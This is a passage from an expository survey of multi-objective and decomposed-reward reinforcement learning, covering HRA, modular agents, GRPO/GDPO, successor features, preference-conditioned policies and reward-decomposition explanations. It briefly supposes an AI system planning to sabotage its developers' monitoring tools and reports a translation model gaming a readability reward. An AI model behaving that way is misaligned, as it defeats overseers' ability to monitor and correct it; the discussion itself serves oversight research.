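The second test was the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. HRA learned nearly 1,800 predictions, each about reaching one location in a maze. It valued a pellet or a ghost by multiplying the prediction for its location by the points at stake. The screen has about 10⁷⁷ possible states, but each prediction depends on only about 1,000. The table compares HRA's scores with those of A3C, a standard actor-critic method. In the random-start test, games began at points taken from a human's game.

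| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, from pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, from object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier AI result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

HRA trained on about 150 million frames and A3C on 800 million. Giving A3C the positions of the objects made little difference, so HRA's high score doesn't come from that preprocessing. But HRA also had a built-in assumption that an object's value depends only on where it is, a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost, and a bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. Its reported score also came from the best of several settings. The fruit task is therefore better evidence that separate predictions help, even though its result is less impressive.

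Summing the heads' predictions also caused trouble in Ms. Pac-Man. As HRA learned more about ghosts, the combined penalty for them outweighed the last few pellets, and the agent became too cautious to finish a level. Van Seijen and colleagues had to rescale the heads that predicted points and reduce the penalty for ghosts before the better predictions helped.

Separate predictions don't always speed up learning, even in neural networks. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) split the critic of a widely used actor-critic method by reward component. Their agent performed about as well as the ordinary version while learning more predictions. They valued the extra predictions mainly for finding faults in an agent's design.

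### Help from auxiliary predictions

Separate predictions might help only because they train the network's hidden layers. UNREAL, a 2017 system by Jaderberg and colleagues, uses this effect in an agent with a single reward. The agent also learns auxiliary tasks, which it doesn't need for choosing an action. The features its network develops for these tasks can help it predict the reward. If HRA's advantage came from such features, a single-value agent could get the same benefit by predicting each fruit as an auxiliary task.

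Van Seijen and colleagues argue that HRA's benefit doesn't come from learning better features. They note that UNREAL's reported gain on Atari games was minimal, which suggests that standard networks already find the features they need there. In Ms. Pac-Man, HRA also used tables, which have no hidden layers to improve.

This is a good argument for Ms. Pac-Man, but in the main comparison on the fruit task, all ten heads shared a hidden layer. A direct control would add an eleventh head that learns only the total and chooses every action. If this agent learned as fast as HRA, the separate predictions would help with training but wouldn't be needed to choose actions. Neither the DQN nor A3C made extra predictions of this kind, so the experiments don't rule this out.

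### Agents with four needs

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments on an agent with four bodily needs. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step and rose when the agent moved onto a square with that resource. Its task was to keep all four levels at 5. At each step it saw its four levels and the amount of each resource in the three-by-three area around it. It had one continuous run of 30,000 steps to learn.

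The researchers compared a single DQN with a modular agent that added up the action values of four DQNs, one for each need. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters. They used a discount factor of 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the single DQN. A low discount factor also limits overestimation by separate Q-learners, so it may have suited the modular agent too. Every module received the full input, so the modular agent had no advantage from smaller inputs.

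Both agents started with entirely random actions, and the share of random actions then fell gradually to 1%. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single DQN improved with longer periods, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single DQNs even with a one-step period. The researchers explain that the modules explore for one another. When the water module leads the agent to water, the food module gets data about squares it would never have led the agent to visit.

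This benefit comes from having several drives, but not necessarily from better credit assignment. The modular agent may have collected more useful experience, and a single learner might have learned just as well from it. Researchers could check this by training a single DQN on the modular agent's experience.

The two agents also had different goals. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target, the single DQN's reward at each step was the reduction in

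D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

while each module's reward was the reduction in its own dᵢ². Suppose two levels are 4 and 2 units too low and the others are on target. Reducing the smaller shortfall to 1 lowers D from 16.5 to 16.0, so the single DQN earns about 0.5. The corresponding module would earn 4 − 1 = 3. Reducing the larger shortfall to 3 would earn 6.6 and 7. The single DQN therefore had much less reason to attend to the smaller need, although the researchers judged both agents by the total distance from the targets.

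This difference matters even more in their second experiment, where they fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the run, far outside anything the agents had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single DQN's levels drifted without a clear recovery. If the reward followed the formula above, however, the fourth level added 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the root. Reducing another shortfall from 2 to 1 would give the single DQN a reward of only 0.03, compared with 3 if the fourth level were on target. The module for that shortfall would still receive 3. A fairer comparison would give a single DQN the sum of the modules' rewards.

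*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same four researchers, extended the work. It reports that modular agents also coped better with changing environments and with a growing number of needs. It attributes these advantages to exploration and to more efficient representation, but only more efficient representation would improve learning from the same experience. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites the two studies as support for keeping objectives separate. The studies do support modular agents of this kind, but at least in the 2022 experiments, the agents with separate predictions also explored differently and used a different reward.

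### Two answers and two criteria

Developers face a similar problem when they train a language model to satisfy several criteria. With GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, they usually add up each answer's rewards, then subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation.

GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method, carries out these steps separately for each reward and then adds the results. It also rescales the sums across the whole batch, but the examples below leave out this step. The table shows the second answer's score under both methods. The first answer's score is always the negative of this.

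| First answer's rewards | Second answer's rewards | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.92) | 0.71 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.49) | 0.71 | 0 |

Only GDPO gives a higher score for meeting both criteria than for meeting one. The third row shows a problem that *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes. If two rewards trade off against each other, their totals barely differ, and dividing by the totals' small standard deviation turns noise into a large score. GDPO avoids this because the large differences in the two rewards cancel.

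GDPO has the opposite weakness. In the fourth row, a difference of 0.01 in the second reward cancels a difference of 1 in the first, because both become 0.71 after rescaling. If the first reward is for a correct answer and the second for style, the model learns nothing from getting the answer right. The effect is usually weaker in larger groups.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, points out that larger groups also allow GDPO to distinguish answers with equal totals. If one of four answers meets only the first criterion, two meet only the second and the fourth meets neither, GRPO gives each of the first three a score of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer that met the first criterion and 0.37 to the two that met the second, because success on the first criterion was rarer. But GDPO still fails to distinguish some answers with equal totals. Liu and colleagues say that it gives nonzero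 scores when two of three answers meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. The separate scores are nonzero, but with equal weights they cancel when added.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs in the right format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They trained another model of the same size on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. It solved 29.4% of a set of competition problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO.

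The results for two larger models were less clear. GRPO was as accurate as GDPO or slightly more accurate in five of ten mathematics comparisons, but GDPO kept more answers within the length limit in all ten. For a coding model trained with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs and its answers were less often too long.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed the same separate rescaling a few months earlier in *MO-GRPO*, and they explain why some rewards have little effect under the usual method. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of about 5.1. The total's correlation is 0.2 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. After separate rescaling, both correlations are 0.71.

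They trained a model to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all, scoring 0.99 for readability in one example. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were rescaled separately.

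These gains don't require the model to use separate values when it chooses its words. For any one question, GDPO's score is a weighted sum of the rewards, with each weight inversely proportional to that reward's standard deviation. A designer who noticed that readability varied more could have given it less weight and might have prevented the failure. GDPO makes this adjustment automatically for each question. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared rescaling the rewards before adding them with rescaling afterward, keeping everything else fixed. Accuracy stayed at its peak when rescaling came first, but peaked early and then declined when adding came first.

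Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, GRPO would give ±0.5 for meeting one criterion and ±1 for meeting two, which also preserves the difference. In the tool-calling experiment, however, GRPO without the division never produced the right format. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) still omits the division from all its methods, because dividing distorts the result of training by an amount that depends on group size.

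Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that keeping rewards separate isn't always best. They changed the length reward so that a model received it only for correct answers. With this change, the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7% on the competition problems. Replacing GRPO with GDPO had produced a smaller gain, from 50.2% to 53.1%. However, the changed reward also increased the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

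Rescaling can also give a minor reward too much influence. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that agents trained with GRPO collapsed when researchers rewarded them for predicting what they would observe next. These rewards could change the total for a task only by a small, fixed amount. But if all attempts earn the same task reward, they differ only in their prediction rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards can make the difference large. Rewarding a prediction can therefore do damage even when the same prediction might be harmless as an auxiliary task.

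### Which words earned the reward

GRPO and GDPO produce one score for the whole answer and apply it to every token. Suppose a model solves a math problem correctly but says it is only 10% sure. If it scores +1 for the solution and −1 for the stated confidence, the sum is zero, and the model learns neither to repeat the solution nor to change the stated confidence. An actor trained on the sum of several critics' errors has the same problem, because the sum doesn't show which outcome caused it.

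*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores separate for longer. In this example, its method would apply +1 to the tokens of the solution and −1 to the tokens that state the confidence. The right level of confidence depends on whether the solution was correct, so the method compares the later part of an answer only with the later parts of other answers that reached a similar result. On mathematics tasks, it reduced interference between the rewards and was competitive with a leading method that uses a single, carefully designed reward. The blockwise method works only if the designer knows which part of the text each reward concerns.

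Credit assignment can be made finer even with a single reward. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has one reward for completing a long task. A judge picks out a stretch of actions that may have been decisive, and the system continues the task several times from just before that stretch and from just after it. If the runs that start after the stretch succeed more often, the actions in it receive extra credit. The additional runs take more computation, but the agent doesn't have to predict several kinds of outcome.

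## Can priorities be changed after learning?

An agent's priorities may change after it has learned. For example, an animal may get thirsty, or a developer may decide that one of the rewards was a mistake. Advocates of separate predictors expect an agent with them to act on new weights at once, whereas an agent with a single learned value has to wait for new experience.

### Why a single value lags behind

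Suppose an animal passes four places on its way to berries worth 10, and has learned a value of 10 for each place, without discounting. The berries then stop being rewarding, but the animal keeps taking the same path. Temporal-difference learning moves each place's value towards the value of the next place, so on the first trip only the last place's value falls. The first place's value doesn't begin to fall until the fourth trip. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the last place loses half its value in 7 trips and the first place in 37.

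If the animal has separate values, its prediction of 10 units of food is still correct. It changes the weight of food from 1 to 0, and all four totals drop to zero before it takes another step.

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes gives the example of someone who watches football for years without realizing that they do it to fit in with friends. If admiration stopped being rewarding, they would first stop making jokes, later stop caring about fitting in, and only then give up football. Byrnes thinks a developer who changes a reward for safety reasons can't wait for an AI system to adjust this gradually, and can't retrain it from scratch either. With separate values, the evaluator for admiration would already have learned that football leads to admiration, however indirectly, so removing its weight would immediately lower the total for football.

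A commenter replied that the delay affects only agents that don't plan. An agent that simulates the future would see at once that social approval is no longer worth seeking. But Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* that simulating every possible course of action can take a lot of computation, and that a model of a complex world is hard to learn.

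In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) train an agent to learn one value, Q, for the task and another, U, for exploration. The agent acts on Q + κU, so an experimenter can stop the exploration at any time by setting κ to zero. Designers often use a single value instead, adding a bonus to the reward when the agent visits unfamiliar places. The bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar, but the learned value still contains the earlier, larger bonuses, so the agent may go back and forth between places where it has nothing left to discover.

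### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of this method. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements of what has just happened:

r = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ.

The action value under a policy π is then

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ,ₜ] = Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ^π(s, a),

where

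ψᵢ^π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗφᵢ,ₜ].

The ψᵢ are the successor features. Each one is the discounted amount of a feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and follows π afterwards. They satisfy

ψᵢ^π(s, a) = E[φᵢ + γψᵢ^π(s′, π(s′))],

so any method that learns action values can learn them, with the feature in place of the reward. The weights don't appear in this equation. As long as the policy stays the same, a change in the weights leaves every successor feature correct.

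The features can themselves be rewards, in which case successor features are ordinary action values, as Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) note in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*. An animal with evaluators for food, water and danger already has successor features for three rewards.

An agent can also track features that don't matter to it yet. In their 2020 article, Barreto and colleagues describe a commuter who buys coffee on the way to work. One route has a length of 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. On a day when the commuter has already eaten, the weights are −1.5 for length, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, and the route is worth −6 + 3 = −3. On a hungry day, food gets a weight of 1, and the commuter can work out that the same route is worth 2 without walking it again.

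### The fork and the puddle

Successor features remain correct only for the policy the agent followed while learning them, and new priorities may require a different policy.

Suppose an animal's burrow is close to a puddle worth 2 units of water. A longer path leads from the burrow to a fork, where the left branch has berries worth 6 units of food and the right branch has a spring worth 5 units of water. There is no discounting. The animal has trained only when hungry, so it always turns left at the fork. Its water evaluator therefore predicts 0 for the walk to the fork, which is correct for an animal that turns left.

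When thirst becomes the priority, the weight of food drops to 0 and the weight of water rises to 1. The walk to the fork now totals 0 and the puddle totals 2, so the animal drinks from the puddle and misses the spring. Its evaluators' predictions are correct for the old policy, so making them more accurate wouldn't help.

The animal makes this mistake only when it is away from the fork. If someone carried it there, it would compare turning left with turning right, and it would know that turning right brings 5 units of water, provided it had occasionally tried that branch while exploring. Reweighting can therefore correct the next action, but it doesn't change which later actions the evaluators' estimates are based on.

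### Several policies

The remedy is to learn a second policy, with its own predictions. If the animal has also trained when thirsty, it knows a policy that turns right at the fork.

| Option at the burrow | Food and water if it later turns left | Food and water if it later turns right | Best total when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the fork | (6, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Puddle | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |

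For each option, the animal now computes the total under each policy and keeps the higher one. It walks to the fork, repeats the comparison there and turns right. Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalized policy improvement, or GPI. For a set of known policies πⱼ, the agent takes the action

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxⱼ Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ^πⱼ(s, a).

The order matters: GPI adds up each policy's outcomes before choosing among the totals. With weights of 0.5 each, the walk to the fork is worth 3 under the first policy and 2.5 under the second, so GPI values it at 3. Separate Q-learners would each predict the value of their own best turn, 6 and 5, for a weighted total of 5.5, even though the animal can't turn both ways.

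Barreto and colleagues prove that, if every prediction is within ε of the truth,

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxⱼ Q^πⱼ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

With exact predictions, the new policy is at least as good as every known policy, from every state and after every action. Errors can weaken this guarantee. If γ is 0.9 and each prediction is off by 0.1, the new policy can be worse than a known one by up to 2, which is as much as the whole puddle is worth.

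GPI can do better than the guarantee because it compares the policies again at every step. Suppose the fork also has a middle branch that leads to a marsh with (4, 4), and food and water each have a weight of 0.5. Neither known policy goes there, but an animal that has explored the branch knows it is worth 4, more than the berries or the spring, so it goes to the marsh once it reaches the fork. But at the burrow, it still values the walk to the fork at only 3. If there is a clearing nearby with (3.5, 3.5), the animal will go there and never reach the marsh. The commuter has the same limitation. On some days the best route passes two cafes, but the commuter finds it only if a known route already connects them.

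A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new weights. The loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε),

where φ_max is the length of the longest possible feature vector and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has learned an optimal policy. Earlier, the hungry animal's weights for food, water and danger were (1, 0.5, 1) and the thirsty animal's were (0.3, 1, 1), a distance of 0.86. If γ is 0.8 and the longest reward vector is that of the berries, (7.5, 1.25, 0), the loss can be up to 65. This promises nothing to an animal for which the whole trip is worth 4.5. If the weights moved by only 0.01, however, the bound would be 0.76. The theorem therefore supports small adjustments near familiar priorities much better than a switch from food to water.

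In 2018, Barreto and colleagues extended the result to rewards that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. The bound then has another term, which grows with the largest difference between the new reward and the weighted sum the agent uses to approximate it.

In the experiments, agents also adapted immediately but imperfectly. In a 2020 experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent on a grid of 100 squares learned one policy for finding coffee and another for finding food. When asked to find coffee but avoid food, it did reasonably well at once, although it had never practiced avoiding anything. A Q-learning agent trained on this particular task started far behind but eventually overtook it.

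In an earlier experiment, an agent walked through four rooms and picked up three kinds of objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 changes, an agent using successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies by another method. That second agent earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. But the agent using successor features stored a new set of them every time the rewards changed. Barreto and colleagues suggest saving memory by adding a set only when the new weights are far enough from all the stored ones.

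### What changes at once and what doesn't

A change in the weights immediately affects the totals of the options an agent compares. It doesn't affect the policy the predictions assume, the agent's habitual actions, or the options that come to mind. A separate actor also keeps its old training until new errors change it. Byrnes still considers a change in the comparison good enough for safety, because he expects an AI system to consult its values when it makes dangerous new plans.

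This argument is stronger for removing a priority than for adding one. After a removal, the comparison can reject whatever the actor still suggests. But if a developer adds a reward for honesty, the comparison can only choose among the actor's suggestions, and an actor that never had a reason to produce an honest answer may not suggest one. The thirsty animal at its burrow had a similar problem, because it had no policy that turned right.

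Predictions about safety can also go out of date when another weight changes. A hungry animal's danger evaluator rates the walk to the fork by the risks on the left branch. If a fox lives on the right branch, that rating will be too favorable when the animal is thirsty and sets out intending to turn right. The animal will discover this at the fork if its evaluator has learned about the fox, but in other situations an agent may discover the danger too late to turn back. A developer who relies on reweighting would need danger predictions for the new behavior as well as the old.

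Changing one of an agent's weights also won't affect its behavior while it carries out a long habitual routine without comparing options. In Bogacz's model of the striatum, habit and current goals jointly determine how hard a rat presses a lever, so a change in the goal only partly changes the behavior. Byrnes's conclusion is reasonable for an agent that generates a plan, evaluates it and drops it if the total is low, but it would be unsafe to extend it to an agent whose actor can do harm without this check. An agent can also recompute every total correctly and still act badly if its policies don't suit the new priorities.

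### Weights as an input

A designer can also make an agent's priorities adjustable without separate values, by giving the network the weights as an input alongside the state and training it under many different weights. The agent then learns a single action value Q(s, a, w), or a policy π(a | s, w), and a user changes its priorities by entering new weights. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many methods of this kind turn the problem into a weighted single-reward problem, much as critics of multi-objective learning would recommend.

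Training an agent under each priority is a serious alternative to learning separate values. An agent that has trained both hungry and thirsty learns that the fork is worth 6 when it is hungry and 5 when it is thirsty. When thirsty, it walks to the spring, even though it has never predicted food and water separately. The agent that reweighted separate values learned under a single policy ended up at the puddle because it had no experience of acting on the new priority.

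Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how one step of experience can train an agent for several sets of weights. Each time the agent acts, the algorithm stores the step along with extra copies, each with different, randomly chosen weights and the reward the agent would have received under them. Computing these rewards requires the separate reward components, so the designer can't keep only their sum, even though the agent can learn a single value.

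They tested the method on a particle that had to reach a target quickly without using much fuel. As the weight on time increased, the particle arrived sooner and used more fuel, as it should. Its behavior was nearly optimal. When saving fuel matters more, the best strategy is to accelerate hard, coast and then brake hard, but the agent learned to accelerate gently. When time had no weight at all, the agent should have stayed still, but it kept up a small acceleration and never reached the target.

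An agent with more objectives has more combinations of weights to practice. If the weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 combinations and four allow 286. Friedman and Fontaine expect an agent to need more samples as the number of objectives grows, although their agent still learned suitable behavior for four.

How the designer chooses the training weights also matters. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), an agent learning to drive a truck spends half its practice on the weights that seem most likely to lead to an improvement and half on weights that proved useful earlier. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that unintentionally narrows the range of weights the agent practices with.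 After each attempt, the method replaces the weights the agent was supposed to follow with the trade-off it achieved. A simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps, so many different weights are replaced with the same narrow trade-off, and the agent gets little practice with others.

The network has to estimate values between the weights it was trained on. Let the weight of water be w and the weight of food 1 − w. The best total at the fork is the larger of 6(1 − w) and 5w, which is 3 at w = 0.5. A network trained only at w = 0 and w = 1 has learned the values 6 and 5, and if it draws a straight line between them, it will predict 5.5. An agent with two policies and separate values computes 3 exactly, because the value of a fixed policy is a straight line in the weights. The same arithmetic works for negative weights, like the one for avoiding food, which a network trained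 only on positive weights may handle badly.

| | One policy, reweighted | Two policies with GPI | Weights as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values for each action, with three outcomes | 3 | 6 | 1 for each setting of the weights |
| Weights needed in training | One setting | One setting for each policy | Many settings |
| Under new weights | Correct totals, but for the old behavior | At least as good as the best known policy | No guarantee |
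| Water for the thirsty animal | 2 | 5 | 5, if it has practiced being thirsty |

The guarantees in the table assume exact predictions. The methods also overlap, since Barreto and colleagues point out that the best total under GPI is, like Q(s, a, w), a function of the state, the action and the weights. The two differ in how the agent computes them.

### Does the agent respond to its weights?

A network that takes weights as input doesn't necessarily use them. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can ignore its weights and still score well on standard measures. Hypervolume, for example, depends only on which trade-offs an agent achieves, not on which weights led to them. Suppose an agent brings 10 units of food and no water when the user asks for water, and 10 units of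 water and no food when the user asks for food. Its hypervolume is the same as if it had swapped the two responses and brought what the user asked for. Its expected utility, another common measure, is also the same, because that measure scores each set of weights by the best result the agent produced under any weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking whether a higher weight on an objective goes with a higher return for it. The agent that brings the opposite of what the user asks for would get the lowest possible score on this test.

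*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses measures of this kind to compare weight-conditioned agents with and without separate values. Simulated humanoid robots had to walk while a user adjusted five aspects of their style, such as energy use, arm swing and smoothness. All the policies received the weights as an input. One version used the weights to combine the rewards, then learned a single value. The other had a separate critic for each reward and used the weights to combine the advantages. The researchers tested both versions in two software frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, with three training runs for each.

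| Measure | ProtoMotions, one value | ProtoMotions, separate | MimicKit, one value | MimicKit, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended response to a weight | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.510 | 0.485 |
| Unintended change in other styles | 0.285 | 0.108 | 0.402 | 0.350 |
| Ratio of intended to unintended | 1.61 | 2.16 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Reward for the walking task | 0.761 | 0.409 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

In both frameworks, separate critics made the control more selective. In ProtoMotions, however, the robots with separate critics responded only half as strongly to the intended weight and did much worse at walking. They may have shown fewer unintended changes partly because all their behavior changed less, although the higher ratio suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In MimicKit, the two versions were almost equal at walking, and the separate critics covered a wider range of trade-offs, the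 opposite of the ProtoMotions result. Huang and colleagues conclude that no method was best on every measure. Both versions let the user change priorities after training, but a user who wants to adjust one style without disturbing the others has some reason to prefer separate critics.

### Language models

Developers usually deploy a language model without a critic, so there are no separate values to reweight. The model can still take priorities as an input. Huang and colleagues mention SteerLM, a 2023 method in which a user specifies the attributes an answer should have and the model generates text to match. They contrast it with Constitutional AI, where written principles guide training but don't give the user a continuous control afterwards. They also cite successors from 2025 and 2026 that extend steering to finer-grained value priorities and adapt a model more efficiently to different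 users' trade-offs.

Another approach is to train one copy of a model for each reward, such as helpfulness or safety, and let a user combine the copies later. Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, averages the copies' parameters, weighted by the user's priorities. This produces a single model, so generating text takes no more computation than with one copy. But neural networks are nonlinear, so the combined model doesn't necessarily behave like an average of the copies.

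Multi-Objective Decoding, from 2024, leaves the models unchanged and combines their probabilities for each next token. One version raises each model's probability to the power of the weight given to that model, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. In this example, three words could come next.

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
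| Safe model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Combined, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Combined, 0.8 helpful and 0.2 safe | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

With equal weights, the most likely word is B, which neither model ranks first. A user can change the weights in the middle of an answer, but every model has to run for every token.

The reason for multiplying comes from the way developers fine-tune these models. They typically reward good answers but penalize the model for moving too far from the original. If training finds the optimum, the model for reward i gives a complete answer y a probability proportional to

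p₀(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β),

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Raising these probabilities to the powers wᵢ, which add up to 1, and multiplying them gives

p₀(y) exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β).

Training on the weighted sum of the rewards would have produced exactly the same result. For complete answers, the user can therefore choose any weights and get the right model without further training.

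However, the system chooses one token at a time, which makes the calculation inexact. Each model's probability for the next token reflects how that model would finish the answer. Suppose an opening sentence can lead to either a detailed ending or a cautious one. The helpful model gives the opening a high probability because it would write the detailed ending, and the safe model also gives it a high probability because it would write the cautious one. The combined probability is therefore high, even though the answer can have only one ending and possibly neither would satisfy both rewards. The separate Q-learners at the fork made the same mistake, because each computed its values as if its own best turn would be taken.

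## Do separate values show why an action was chosen?

A single value does little to explain an agent's action to a user or developer, because it shows only that the agent rated one action above another. Byrnes makes this complaint in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. Suppose a developer notices an AI system thinking about its own thought processes. The thought's high value doesn't show whether it is a harmless improvement or part of a plan to sabotage the developer's monitoring tools. With separate values, the developer could at least see which reward the system expects the thought to bring.

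### Subtracting one action from another

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain a choice by comparing the chosen action with an alternative. For each kind of outcome i, they compute

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, chosen action) − Qᵢ(s, alternative)

and draw the results as a bar chart. If the agent weights its values, each difference needs the same weight. For the hungry animal that prefers the bush to the stream, the weighted differences are +6 for food, −2 for water and −1 for danger, which add up to the bush's lead of 3. When the animal is thirsty, its predictions stay the same but it prefers the stream, by +4 for water, +1 for danger and −1.8 for food. An explanation therefore has to include the weights.

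A chart with many bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its first part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The bush's disadvantages add up to 3 and its advantage in food is 6, so food alone is sufficient.

The second part lists the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. These are the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the advantages left after the smallest one is removed from the set. For the bush, nothing is left after removing food, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the largest, water. Together, the two parts give the explanation that the animal chose the bush for its food even though the stream has more water.

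The method shortens an explanation more when there are more outcomes. Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 4 and 1 and disadvantages of 6 and 2. The disadvantages total 8, so the explanation includes the advantages of 5 and 4, which together outweigh them. It also includes the disadvantage of 6, because that alone would outweigh the 5 if the 4 were left out. The explanation therefore contains three of the five reasons.

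This arithmetic works only if the agent adds its values up. An animal that scores each option by its scarcer supply prefers a marsh with 4 units of food and 4 of water to berries with 10 of food and no water. Compared with the berries, the marsh offers 6 less food and 4 more water, a total of −2, which seems to favor the berries. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) handles agents with nonlinear scores with integrated gradients. This method moves gradually from one option's predictions to the other's and adds up how much each prediction changes the score along the way. Between the berries and the marsh, water is the scarcer supply until the end, so it gets credit for the whole gain of 4.

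### What users learn from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such charts on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, each time predicting which of four objects it would attack before seeing what it did. One group also saw bars for six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy or friendly forts. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

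People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither, but there was no significant improvement with either explanation alone. When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen bars did better than those who hadn't.

The accuracy of people's predictions varied from one decision to the next and didn't improve over time in any group. At three decision points, the people who saw both explanations were the least accurate and those who saw neither were the most accurate. At another, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, apparently because the bars didn't show how much the agent's own health mattered.

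Two later projects tested whether people could tell which of two rewards mattered more to an agent. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities to drive on a highway or play Pac-Man, and analyzed answers from 127 and 159 people. In both settings, participants who saw still images with bars identified the priorities more often than those who saw short videos without bars. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, which display almost exactly what participants had to find out.

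Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos of what would have happened if a driving agent had taken its second-best action. They forced the agent to take that action, let it follow its own policy for a few steps, and showed the result alongside what it had actually done. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

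| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos with the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos with the alternative | 64% | 63% |

Participants did much better with both the bars and the videos than with either alone, so the two seem to provide different information. Yet 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last. A developer who chose explanations by user preference might therefore drop the most helpful one.

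### What designers found

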